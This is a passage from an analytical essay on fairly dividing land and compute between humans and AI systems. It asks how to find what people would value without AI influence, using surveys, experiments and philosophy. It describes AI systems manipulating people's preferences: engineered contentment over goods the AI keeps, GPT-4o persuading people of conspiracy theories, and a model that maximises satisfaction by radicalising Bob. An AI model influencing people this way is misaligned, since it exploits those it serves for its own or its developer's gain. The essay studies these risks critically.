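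On average, these people changed their answers to the repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They changed their answers least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when they found a choice difficult, weighed many features or took a long time to decide.

A judge can reduce this kind of noise by asking more than once. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, and their answers are independent, a single answer is wrong 20% of the time. The majority of three answers is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of five about 6%.

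Repetition doesn't help if the preference itself is changing. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and found that two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 people whose answers and models were both less stable than the median, an AI model trained on one session got worse at predicting later choices as time passed, in three of the four sessions the researchers tested. Some of these people may have been tired, and others may have reached a more considered view. The researchers could not tell which from the choices alone, and they leave open whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or some combination.

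This matters more for the land-and-compute division when the recorded value is close to the threshold of 0.2. If the recorded value is 1 but the person's usual value could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, they envy the AI throughout that range, and removing the envy takes between 36 and 42 units of compute. If the recorded value is 0.25 and the usual value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.3, it takes between 0 and 17 units.

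### When people know that an AI will learn from their answers

A new survey could ask better questions, but people would probably know what it was for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied how that knowledge affects behaviour. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, each offering them between $1 and $6. Half supposedly came from an AI and half from another person.

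In the first experiment, with 213 people, the researchers told about half that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group. The second experiment, with about 335 people, added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to face it themselves, so the hope of better offers later doesn't explain the result. The stakes were tiny, however. Participants received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

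In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift in five studies. They also invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one the first time went on behaving as if they still were. The researchers think the behaviour had become a habit, but they hadn't asked participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool says that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to refuse unfair offers.

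These results create two problems for anyone compiling a snapshot. If people know that an AI will use their answers, they may answer according to how they want the AI to behave. Baum worried that people would answer tactically, exaggerating for their own benefit, but these participants gave up money even when only strangers would gain. The survey may also change the people who take it, and if it does, later interviews can't show what they would have said without it.

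In Treiman and colleagues' 2023 paper, participants accepted splits proposed by an AI about as often as splits proposed by people. Most earlier studies had found that people accept more unfair offers from computers than from people, though one found the opposite. But insisting on a fair split of $10 is different from valuing compute highly, so a person could reject every $2 offer and still have a w of 0.1.

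### People and goods that no snapshot covers

A child born the day after ChatGPT's release will turn 18 in December 2040. From then on, a growing proportion of adults will have formed no preferences before the release, and many older adults will have been too young in 2022 to have a view about compute. Envy-freeness requires each person to compare shares by their own preferences, so a judge could not meet it by assigning these people their parents' preferences.

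Using a different standard for people with no record from before AI influence causes another difficulty. Suppose a woman of 45 and a man of 18 both value compute at 0.1 after years of talking to the same AI. A record from 2021 shows that she valued it at 1 then, so she is entitled to 40 units of compute and 60 units of land. He has no such record. If the judge uses his current preferences, he gets the same amount of land but no compute, only because he was born later.

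Snapshots also lack values for goods that did not yet exist when they were taken. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all generative AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026, the researchers estimated that half of users would accept about $11. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the figure was $0.52. A judge using a snapshot from that month would conclude that the typical user barely cared about having AI. Better tools probably explain much of the rise, but habit or the AI's own influence may explain some of it, and the surveys can't separate these causes.

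A judge could try to infer a new good's value from older preferences. In 1966, the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people value a good for its characteristics, such as the time it saves. Suppose a record from 2021 shows that someone would have given up 0.1 units of land for an hour of free time. If a unit of compute saves them five hours, w is 0.5 and the original division fails, but if it saves them one hour, w is 0.1 and the division passes. No AI can change the 2021 record, but the verdict also depends on an estimate of what compute can do, which an AI could try to influence.

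### One person cannot live both lives

A counterfactual baseline avoids the need for an old record, but it runs into a more basic difficulty. Let wᵢ(1) be the value that person i puts on compute after contact with AI, and wᵢ(0) the value they would put on it without that contact. The AI's influence on this person is

wᵢ(1) − wᵢ(0).

We can observe an AI user's preferences only with AI influence, and those of someone who has never had contact with AI only without it. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland called this inability to observe both outcomes for the same person the fundamental problem of causal inference. Medical researchers face it too, since a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. They deal with it by giving the drug to a random half of a group and comparing the average outcomes of the two halves.

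For an envy test, the judge needs to know whether each person would envy the AI, so an average effect isn't enough, though it often is for deciding whether to approve a drug. If AI has lowered w by 0.4 on average, it may have lowered it by 0.8 for half the group and not at all for the rest, and the experiment doesn't show who belongs to which half.

### Why non-users are a poor comparison

Without an experiment, a judge might compare AI users with people who don't use AI. Suppose users value compute at 0.4 on average and non-users at 0.3, so that AI seems to have raised w by 0.1. But people choose whether to use AI, and those with the most use for compute may be the first to do so. If the users would have valued compute at 0.8 without AI, the comparison breaks down into

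0.4 − 0.3 = (0.4 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.3).

The first bracket is the AI's effect, a fall of 0.4. The second is the difference that would have existed between the two groups without the AI, and it is large enough to make the fall look like a rise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found differences even among users. Frequent users valued a month's access at $37 more than infrequent users did, after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age, income and education. Using AI may have caused some of that gap, but some of it probably exists because people who already valued AI more chose to use it more often.

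AI can also influence non-users through the people around them. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes experiments with a version of the ultimatum game. People responded to unequal offers before and after learning another person's preferences, and their own attitudes to inequality shifted as a result. An AI that makes one person more accepting of unequal shares could therefore affect that person's friends.

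The number of people without any exposure is also shrinking. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of American adults using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025. Many of the other 44% will have encountered AI in search results or customer service without thinking of themselves as users. A judge looking for unexposed people would have to rely on a small and unusual group, such as people who rarely go online, who may value compute differently for reasons unconnected with AI.

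### What taking the technology away can show

When almost everyone in a population uses a technology, researchers sometimes pay a random group to stop. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. People who deactivated their accounts spent more time with friends and family, knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater wellbeing. Afterwards they used Facebook less and valued it less.

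That last result matters for baselines because it shows that a break from a technology can change how much people value it, though not which valuation is uninfluenced. People may have valued Facebook more before the break partly out of habit, or the break may have taught them something they had never known about life without it. Either way, the later valuation comes from people who used Facebook and then stopped, and they may not want the same things as people who never joined.

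Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran a similar experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users. They asked 306 to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The 14-day group became less lonely than the others, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from an AI. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so ChatGPT seems to have affected their social lives without their intending it.

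The researchers did not ask about compute or fair shares. Their experiment shows that researchers can still randomise AI use among established users, but also that recovering a value of w this way would be hard.

Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or roughly $170 a month. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey, 12% of users turned down even $500 a month. An experiment that excludes such people gives a judge no evidence about those most attached to AI, who may be the people AI has changed the most. Among those in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 19% had used AI at least once when they weren't supposed to.

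A two-week break may also be too short. The difference in how many people participants saw each day was still growing when the experiment ended. A difference in how competent and autonomous they felt appeared only two weeks later, once they were free to use AI again. Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, so the length of past use also matters.

A longer break helps only if the influence wears off. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on policy opinions faded within five to ten months, so a break of that length would have brought most people close to their earlier views. But if an AI has permanently lowered someone's w, a break will not raise it. Researchers will then find little difference between people who stopped using AI and people who didn't, and could wrongly conclude that AI had not influenced them.

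Researchers could more easily learn what people would want without a particular system if they started before its release. A developer could offer a new system to a random half of the towns that applied for it, then a year later ask people in both halves about their preferences for compute. Randomising whole towns would also reduce the influence that reaches non-users through their neighbours. But the comparison would measure only the new system's influence, because earlier systems would already have affected both halves.

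### Using a range of possible values

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind, combined with stated assumptions, would determine it. What AI users would have wanted without AI is usually not identifiable, but a judge may still be able to rule out some possibilities. The economist Charles Manski and others have developed methods for this, called partial identification, which give every possibility that fits the data and the assumptions.

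Suppose the human now values compute at 0.1, and a record from before AI shows a value of 0.6. Assume that AI has not raised the value, and that it would not have risen by itself. The uninfluenced value then lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The threshold of 0.2 is inside this range, so we can't tell whether the original division passes the envy test. Surveying more people would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the value would have changed without AI, not from a small sample.

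Suppose that non-users of the same age and occupation value compute at 0.3. If people who took up AI had at least as much use for compute as those who didn't, the lower limit rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The human would then envy the AI at every value in the range, so the judge can reject the division without knowing the exact value. The table also includes a third range in which every value is below the threshold.

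| Range for w | Verdict on the original division | Compute needed at the lowest value | Compute needed at the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.6 | none | 0 | 33 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | envy | 17 | 33 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | no envy | 0 | 0 |

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make conclusions less believable. Here the verdict depends on the assumption that people who took up AI had more use for compute than those who didn't. The AI's developer could argue the reverse, that people use a company's AI because they don't want to run their own computers. The developer could also point out that 0.3 is a group average, and that this human might have been below 0.2.

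Still, unlike a single estimate, a range shows such disagreements. In Carroll and colleagues' recommender simulations, for example, a judge who saw only the learned model's estimates would not have known how far off they could be.

### Learning from people who choose the same way twice

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) deal with a similar problem, choices that depend on something arbitrary. They illustrate their method with pensions. More employees join a pension plan when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up, so neither enrolment rate shows how many want to save. Goldin and Reck focus on people who would make the same choice under either arrangement.

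The same reasoning works for envy. In an invented example, researchers randomly split a large group in half. They ask one half, who are using AI at the time, whether they would swap 60 units of land for the AI's share, and 70% refuse. They ask the other half after two months without AI, and 30% refuse. The example assumes that contact with AI never makes anyone more willing to swap.

So in the whole group, 30% would refuse the swap in both conditions, 30% would accept it in both, and 40% would refuse only while using AI. If a consistent choice shows what someone really prefers, the people who would accept in both conditions envy the AI and those who would refuse in both do not. The data don't show what the other 40% prefer, so between 30% and 70% of the group is free of envy.

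To narrow this range, researchers have to assume something about how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to the arrangement. If the 40% resemble everyone else, half of them are free of envy, and so is half of the whole group. If people who know little about compute are both easier to sway and less likely to need it, more than half of the group is free of envy.

The method has two weaknesses. It assumes the difference between the conditions is irrelevant to what people really want. That is plausible for the default setting on a pension form but less so for AI, since people may have learned something true from the AI. The method also can't show which group a person belongs to, because each person answered in only one condition. Someone who refused the swap while using AI might be one of the 30% who would always refuse or one of the 40% who can be swayed.

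### Whether there is a true preference to find

The discussion so far has assumed that uninfluenced preferences exist and that we only lack evidence of them. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question that assumption. They argue that many behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, so an economist who corrects for the shell's errors can recover the agent's true preferences. They find no support for such an agent in psychology.

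They imagine a man who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on how the food is displayed. Suppose he also had perfect attention, memory, self-control and powers of reasoning. He might still feel more like cake when it was in front, and that would not be a mistake in reasoning. So correcting his errors doesn't reveal whether he "really" prefers cake or fruit. Similarly, if w depends on who asks and what happened that morning, removing the AI leaves the human under a different set of influences, and w still has no single true value.

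A defender of the counterfactual baseline can reply that the rule requires only what the person would have said or chosen in a stated situation without AI, not a true preference. If they would have said 0.3 in one ordinary situation and 0.6 in another, the original division fails in both. But a division can pass in one plausible situation and fail in another, just as it can under different meanings of "without AI", and somebody then has to choose which situation or meaning to use.

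Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised a different objection in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). They describe a person's behaviour as

π = p(R),

where R is what the person wants and p is the way they turn wants into choices. An observer sees only π, and many combinations of p and R produce the same behaviour. Suppose the human turns down an offer of one unit of compute for half a unit of land. Perhaps they choose well and value compute at 0.1. Or perhaps they value it at 1 but choose badly, because they have come to follow the AI's advice without thinking. On the first reading the original division passes, and on the second it fails.

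More observations of the same kind don't help, because both readings can fit every choice the person makes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem either. Absurd combinations of preferences and ways of choosing can be about as simple as sensible ones, such as one in which a person always picks the option they want least. An observer needs further assumptions about when people choose well.

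People routinely make such assumptions about each other, for example that others usually take what they like, that they make more mistakes when tired or deceived, and that their stated reasons are some evidence of what they prefer. Keswani and colleagues also recommend collecting people's reasons, since choices alone didn't explain why their participants had changed. But in the land-and-compute case, the parties will disagree about whether someone still chooses well after months of talking to an AI, which is the assumption that matters. Evidence from before that contact, or from people who haven't had it, at least avoids this dispute.

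Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences might not determine the standard. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a complete formal description of how an AI would change someone's preferences can leave open which of those preferences should count.

There may also be no fact about what someone would have wanted. The philosopher W. V. Quine asked what would have been true if the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. Bizet might have been Italian, or Verdi might have been French, and there seems to be no fact about which. Similarly, a person without AI might have opened a translation business and needed a lot of compute, or moved to a farm and needed almost none. If the difference depended on a chance meeting that never took place, no one could find out which would have happened.

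One reply comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that some statements about what would have happened are neither true nor false. We can still accept a conclusion that holds however the open question is settled. Similarly, a judge can reject the original division if the human would envy the AI in every life the human might plausibly have led. The calculation is the same as for partial identification, but better evidence could not narrow the range of plausible lives.

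### Who should bear the doubt

When the range includes the threshold, the judge still has to divide the compute, so somebody must lose from the uncertainty. One proposal puts the burden of proof on the party that did the influencing, so the AI keeps its share only if it can show that the human would not have envied that share without the AI's influence.

English law has a similar rule for gifts. If someone gives a trusted adviser a large gift that ordinary motives don't readily explain, the court presumes undue influence. The adviser then has to show that the giver decided freely, often by proving that the giver had independent advice. The court does not need to know what the giver would have done if they had never met the adviser.

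The burden of proof also affects how much evidence the parties collect. If the human has to prove that AI lowered w, a range of 0.1 to 0.6 lets the AI hand over nothing, and its developer gains by preventing anyone from raising the lower end of the range. If the AI bears the burden, the same range requires it to hand over 33 units. A credible study showing that w would have been at most 0.25 would reduce this to 10 units. The developer then has a reason to keep records of conversations, test new systems on random groups and let outsiders study the results. It also has a reason to publish only favourable studies, so the judge would have to require it to register every study before the study begins.

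If there is no fact about what the human would have wanted, assigning the burden of proof doesn't create one. If no evidence could ever show what the human would have wanted, the AI loses every case in which the range includes the threshold, however honestly it behaved. A supporter can defend this result when an AI talks people out of goods it stands to keep. That defence is weaker for an AI that answered a few questions about the weather, so the judge should first require evidence that the AI discussed the goods with the human or had some other real opportunity to change w.

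The judge also has to limit the top of the range. If the human's representatives can assert without evidence that w might have been 10, the AI has to hand over 49 units of compute. The judge could reasonably require them to support the highest value with some evidence of their own, such as an old record or the values of comparable people who have had little contact with AI.

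## Telling moral growth from manipulation

Both baselines protect people from engineered contentment by disregarding the changes an AI has made to their preferences, but some of those changes may be good for them. Neither baseline makes an exception for people who have become wiser, and those who start with the worst preferences lose the most. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would later have questioned them.

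### What a snapshot from 1958 would have fixed

American opinion on interracial marriage shows how much later change a snapshot of preferences can discard. When the polling company Gallup first asked about marriage between Black and white people, in 1958, 4% of Americans approved. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), approval was 20% in 1968, a year after the Supreme Court legalised such marriages nationwide. In the latest reading, from July 2021, it was 94%. Gallup has changed the wording of the question over the years, but that can't explain a 90-point rise.

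Many people changed their minds during this period, so generational replacement doesn't explain the whole rise. Americans aged 50 or over in 2021 had been at least 20 in 1991, when approval was 64% among adults under 30 and lower in the older groups. By 2021, 91% of the over-50s approved, so at least a quarter of them had probably switched to approving. A snapshot of preferences taken in 1991 would have held these people to views they later gave up.

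Suppose a judge in 1958 had divided a town's houses according to the residents' recorded preferences. A white resident who disliked living beside a mixed couple would have envied anyone with a similar house elsewhere, so the judge would have had to give that resident something extra, leaving less for others. Under a snapshot rule, the resident would still be entitled to the extra in 2021, even if they and the couple had been friends for years. Freezing only preferences over goods, and not moral views, wouldn't avoid this problem, because the resident's moral views were part of the reason they valued one house above another.

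Later opinions are not always better than earlier ones. FOX6's *Support for same-sex marriage hits new low, poll shows* (2026) reports that about 65% of Americans favoured legal same-sex marriage in May 2026, six points below the peak of 2022 and 2023. Anyone who calls the earlier rise progress has to call the recent fall a setback, but the percentages don't show which change was the improvement. Someone who opposed interracial marriage in 1958 would have described its growing acceptance over the next sixty years as moral decline. We call that change moral growth because we think the later view is right.

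### Whether artificial minds count as parties

Dividing resources between humans and AI raises the same objection in a more basic form. The rules so far have required that no AI envy anyone, which assumes that an AI is a party to the division and not part of the property. If the judge also uses people's recorded views to decide whether an AI is a party or property, the date of the record may determine the answer.

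The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, polled Americans on this question in 2021, 2023 and late 2024 for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The first wave came before ChatGPT, so it records what people thought about artificial minds before most of them had used a modern chatbot.

*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) found that moral concern for AI was higher in 2021 than the researchers had predicted and had risen significantly by 2023. Over the same period, support for giving sentient AI legal rights barely moved, from 37% to 38%, while support for banning its development rose from 58% to 62%. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66% support for such a ban in late 2024. These trends are compatible, since someone who thinks a sentient AI could suffer has a reason to oppose creating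 one.

Owning land or compute is a legal right, so a judge who followed majority opinion in 2021 or 2023 would probably have divided all the land and compute among the humans and given the AI none. If later contact with AI showed people that they had been wrong, the snapshot would preserve their error.

The survey doesn't show whether contact with AI caused the rise in concern. In the 2024 data, people with more exposure to AI tended to express more moral concern. But Pauketat and colleagues also surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and compared them with a nationally representative sample of 1,099. The Prolific group expressed less concern, even though 64% of them had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the representative sample.

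Support for a ban also differed between the two samples, at 57% and 66%. That gap is slightly larger than the change from 2021 to 2024, so a judge compiling a population record could get a different answer just by recruiting people differently. Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about the trends, and *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) notes that an earlier Sentience Institute survey, on factory farming, failed to replicate.

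An experiment gives clearer evidence that contact can change moral concern. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* describes how Allen and Caviola (2024) prompted a language model to persuade people that harming digital humans would be as bad as harming a typical human. A brief conversation with this model significantly increased participants' concern.

That result is compatible with both moral growth and manipulation. The participants may have heard a good argument for the first time, or they may have responded to a fluent AI that seemed to need their help. In a real division, the AI's developer might also control whatever the AI owns, which would give the company a commercial reason to make its product seem like a being with claims of its own.

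### Evidence that AI can improve judgement

Two studies from 2024, both using models that are now out of date, suggest that AI can help people think better. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it over three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false.

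Follow-up work in 2025 helped explain the result. In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers found that the effect largely disappeared when they stopped the AI from using factual evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Both findings suggest that people were responding to the evidence rather than to the novelty or authority of a machine.

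But similar conversations can also make people's beliefs worse. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The AI argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and was about equally persuasive either way. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the theory. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a corrective conversation reversed the false beliefs it had created.

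So neither an AI's success in changing someone's mind nor the person's satisfaction with the conversation is evidence that the change is an improvement. Researchers in these studies could tell good influence from bad because they could check the claims.

That check is harder to apply to the other study, *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants in small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a divisive political question. A language model drafted statements it predicted the whole group would support, the participants criticised the leading draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

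Agreement is useful, but people can agree more without judging better. A group of Americans in 1958, for example, could have become more united in opposing interracial marriage. The system in the study is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who valued deliberation because people give each other reasons and have to answer them. The study's participants never spoke to one another. The study shows that AI can help people reach a common position, but it doesn't show that someone judging fair shares should give that position more weight than the participants' original ones.

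### Changed beliefs and changed values

A judge can sometimes separate what a person believes from what they value. Someone who wants compute only for the time it saves, as in the earlier example, values it at

w = h × v,

where h is the number of hours they think a unit of compute will save and v is the land they would give up for an hour of free time. If h is 10 and v is 0.1, w is 1.

An AI could lower w to 0.1 by persuading this person that a unit saves only one hour. The judge can check that claim. If it is true, 0.1 is the right value by the person's original aims. If a unit saves ten hours, the judge can restore w to 1. The AI could also lower w to 0.1 without changing h, by persuading the person that an hour of their free time is worth only 0.01 units of land. The judge can't tell whether that change was an improvement by measuring computers.

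Many changes of moral view involve both factual beliefs and moral concern. Opposition to interracial marriage rested partly on false beliefs about race, which evidence could correct, and partly on indifference to the people the laws harmed. The moral status of AI is harder to judge because whether a system can suffer is a question of fact that nobody can yet settle by measurement. Suppose Nadia valued compute at 1 because she planned to run AI systems on it as tools. After months of conversations with an AI, she believes that such systems can suffer, and she no longer wants to own the processors they run on. Her w falls to 0.1, and the AI keeps 40 units of compute as a result. The judge can't correct her belief without knowing whether it is false.

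### The same numbers in two stories

Carroll and colleagues show that information about preferences alone can't separate good influence from bad. In their example, an AI can draw Bob into conspiracy theories. One step of influence puts him in the influenced state, and one step of inaction returns him to the natural state. The table shows how Bob's preferences in each state score each action.

| State | AI does nothing | AI influences |
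|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, with each action scored by the preferences he holds when it is taken. If the AI influences him three times, he scores the first action −100 and the other two 100 each, for a total of 100. If it does nothing three times, the total is 30. Over three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

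Most people would reject that policy, because they trust Bob's natural preferences more than his influenced ones. Three rounds of influence score −300 and inaction scores 30 under his natural preferences, while influence scores 300 and inaction −300 under his influenced ones.

A different story can have the same numbers. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores it at 100 and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. The natural state in the table is now "tired" and the influenced state is "energetic". Many people who wanted to protect Bob from influence will think the AI should nudge Diana.

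A rule that uses only the table has to treat Bob and Diana alike. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI that could be in either story. If influencing Bob is wrong and nudging Diana is right, any such rule must give the wrong answer in one of the stories. Carroll and colleagues admit that the intuition about Diana is open to question, since someone who wants to be left alone may have a right to be.

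Making the scores more extreme doesn't help. Bob in his natural state could strengthen his objection from −100 to −1,000 to stop the AI from influencing him. But Bob in his influenced state could then raise his score to 1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop there. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting between different selves.

A critic could object that the table leaves out what matters, such as whether the conspiracy theories are true and whether Diana asked for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to represent everything relevant and to elicit it from people as scores. But the critic is right that the answer depends on what the table leaves out. We distinguish the stories by what we know about conspiracy theories and exercise, and no formula for combining Bob's or Diana's scores includes that knowledge. The envy test has the same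 limitation, so it can't show whether Nadia learned something or an AI took advantage of her.

### Five tests on three cases

A judge who looks beyond the numbers needs a way to decide which changes to count. People often propose five tests. To apply them, suppose Bob's AI earns money from his attention, and Diana's trainer is a free public service with nothing to gain.

| Test | Bob | Diana | Nadia |
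|---|---|---|---|
| The change survives full disclosure | uncertain | passes | uncertain |
| The person can go back | passes | passes | uncertain |
| The earlier self endorses the change | fails | fails | uncertain |
| The later self endorses the change | passes | passes | passes |
| The influencer gains nothing | fails | passes | fails |

Under Christman's test, a judge might tell Bob how the AI influenced him and the motives behind it. This would expose influence that depends on secrecy, but Bob may stay convinced, because he can believe that a company profited from showing him the truth. There is also little reason to expect much from simply labelling an AI, since participants in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs were about as persuadable whether or not they knew they were talking to one.

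Reversibility doesn't separate Bob from Diana either, because both return to their natural state as soon as the AI stops. Requiring it can also count against moral growth, since somebody who has understood why the old marriage laws were wrong can't easily go back to not understanding, and we wouldn't think better of the change if they could. Reversibility is more useful as a condition on the division itself, because a wrong verdict would do less damage if Nadia could get compute back after changing her mind again.

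Asking the earlier self protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, who doesn't want to exercise until she has started. Similarly, most Americans in 1958 would not have endorsed the view they later held. The test works better if we ask the earlier self about the process of changing her mind instead of the result. For example, before Nadia met the AI, she might have said that she would want to know if AI systems could suffer, but would not want to hear it only from a system that stood to keep her compute.

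All three people endorse the change afterwards, so a test that relied only on the later self's judgment would approve every change, including engineered contentment. Requiring the earlier and later selves to agree goes to the other extreme and rejects both Bob's change and Diana's, as the ParetoUD criterion does.

The last test is who gains, and it gives the expected answers for Bob and Diana. But those answers depend on our assumptions about the AIs' finances. If Diana's trainer charged for every session, her change would fail, and if a sincere believer had shown Bob the conspiracy theories for free, his would pass. The test also rules out persuasion by people with a legitimate grievance. Richard and Mildred Loving, the couple in the 1967 Supreme Court case, had an obvious interest in persuading Americans that their marriage was acceptable. People who suffer an injustice often know the most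 about it and gain the most from ending it. If AI systems can suffer, they may be in the same position.

A change of view that benefits the influencer is therefore suspect, but the benefit alone isn't enough to reject it. In Nadia's case, the judge could ask whether she would reach the same view if she heard the arguments from people who gain nothing when she gives up compute, and also heard the best counterarguments.

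### Growth as something a person does

In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that AI may both cause illegitimate changes in people's values and prevent legitimate ones. In her account, a change is illegitimate, roughly, to the extent that the process behind it weakened the person's ability to notice, question and redirect it.

Ammann's account distinguishes Bob from Diana better than most of the five tests. Conspiracy theories often teach people to distrust every source that might correct them, so Bob gradually loses the means to change his mind. Exercise doesn't change Diana's judgement. In Nadia's case, the judge would have to find out whether she still talks to people who disagree with the AI and whether she can take their arguments seriously. Ammann's account is therefore similar to the formation conditions in the earlier section, and it has the same weakness. An AI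 could leave Nadia's general ability to reason intact, or even improve it, while choosing what she hears about this one question.

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people who work at acquiring a value they don't yet have, a change that neither the earlier nor the later self can approve in the usual way. Someone may take a class in classical music because they sense that it is worth loving, although they find it dull. They can't fully explain their reason, because only someone who already loved the music could do that. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person only partly grasps. On her view, the student isn't irrational, and the person they hope to become sets the standard for their efforts.

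Aspiration explains how someone can be responsible for a change they needed help to make. An AI could provide that help, as a teacher does for a music student. If Diana hired the trainer because she wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise, her refusal on the sofa counts for less than it would if her employer had installed the trainer on her phone. A snapshot is unfair to an aspiring person because it records the weak preference they have now and leaves out the one they are trying to develop.

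Nadia's case is harder to describe as aspiration if she never set out to change. Bob might also claim to be an aspirant, since many conspiracy theorists say they are learning to see what others miss. Callard explains how people can reasonably pursue a value they don't yet understand, but a judge still has to decide whether the value is worth having.

### Asking other people whether a change was wise

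Another option is to ask people who were not part of the change. *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method for this. A language model first interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, so that they replace a slogan such as "pro-life" with something more specific, such as whether the reply is kind or supportive.

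The model then writes short stories about people who move from one of these values to another, and participants say whether the person in each story became wiser. Each judgement becomes an arrow from one value to the other, and the arrows together form a "moral graph". In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% thought the graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

The moral graph records judgements about moving from one state to another, which are missing from the table about Bob. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can score an AI's actions from each state but can't directly express a preference about such a move. They add that allowing these preferences might help to capture which influence is legitimate.

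Telling moral growth from manipulation requires more than a ranking of preferences. Edelman and colleagues, who include all three developers of the moral graph, point out that if a model contains only preferences, the move from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like an arbitrary change of taste. They suggest signs of improvement that don't require a full moral theory. One value may correct an error or omission in another, or a broader value may explain when each of two conflicting values should give way. For example, respect for the other person can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

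By this standard, Nadia's change would count as an improvement if her old view had left out the interests of beings that have them. But whether it did is still unsettled, and the people judging it may be no better informed than she is. A moral graph made in 1958 would probably have shown an arrow pointing away from interracial marriage. The method also relies on a language model to conduct the interviews and write the stories, so an AI with a stake in the answer might influence the panel as well as Nadia. It works best when the participants have relevant experience and no AI company with a stake in the result controls the model that interviews them.

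### A baseline that people may revise

One compromise is to start from a snapshot of people's preferences before AI influence and let them revise it only under conditions strict enough to keep out an AI's persuasion.

Correcting facts is the easiest case. If independent tests show how many hours a unit of compute saves, the judge can update w without deciding anything about the person's moral views.

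For other changes, the judge could require a waiting period during which the person has no contact with any AI that gains from the revision. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 85% of AI's effect on policy opinions had worn off after five to ten months. Suppose an AI lowers w from 1 to 0.2, which would let it keep all its compute, and this influence fades at the same rate. After a waiting period of that length, w will be back to about 0.88, and the AI will have to hand over about 39 units. The first study of conspiracy beliefs suggests that a well-founded change is more likely to last, although a false belief can last too.

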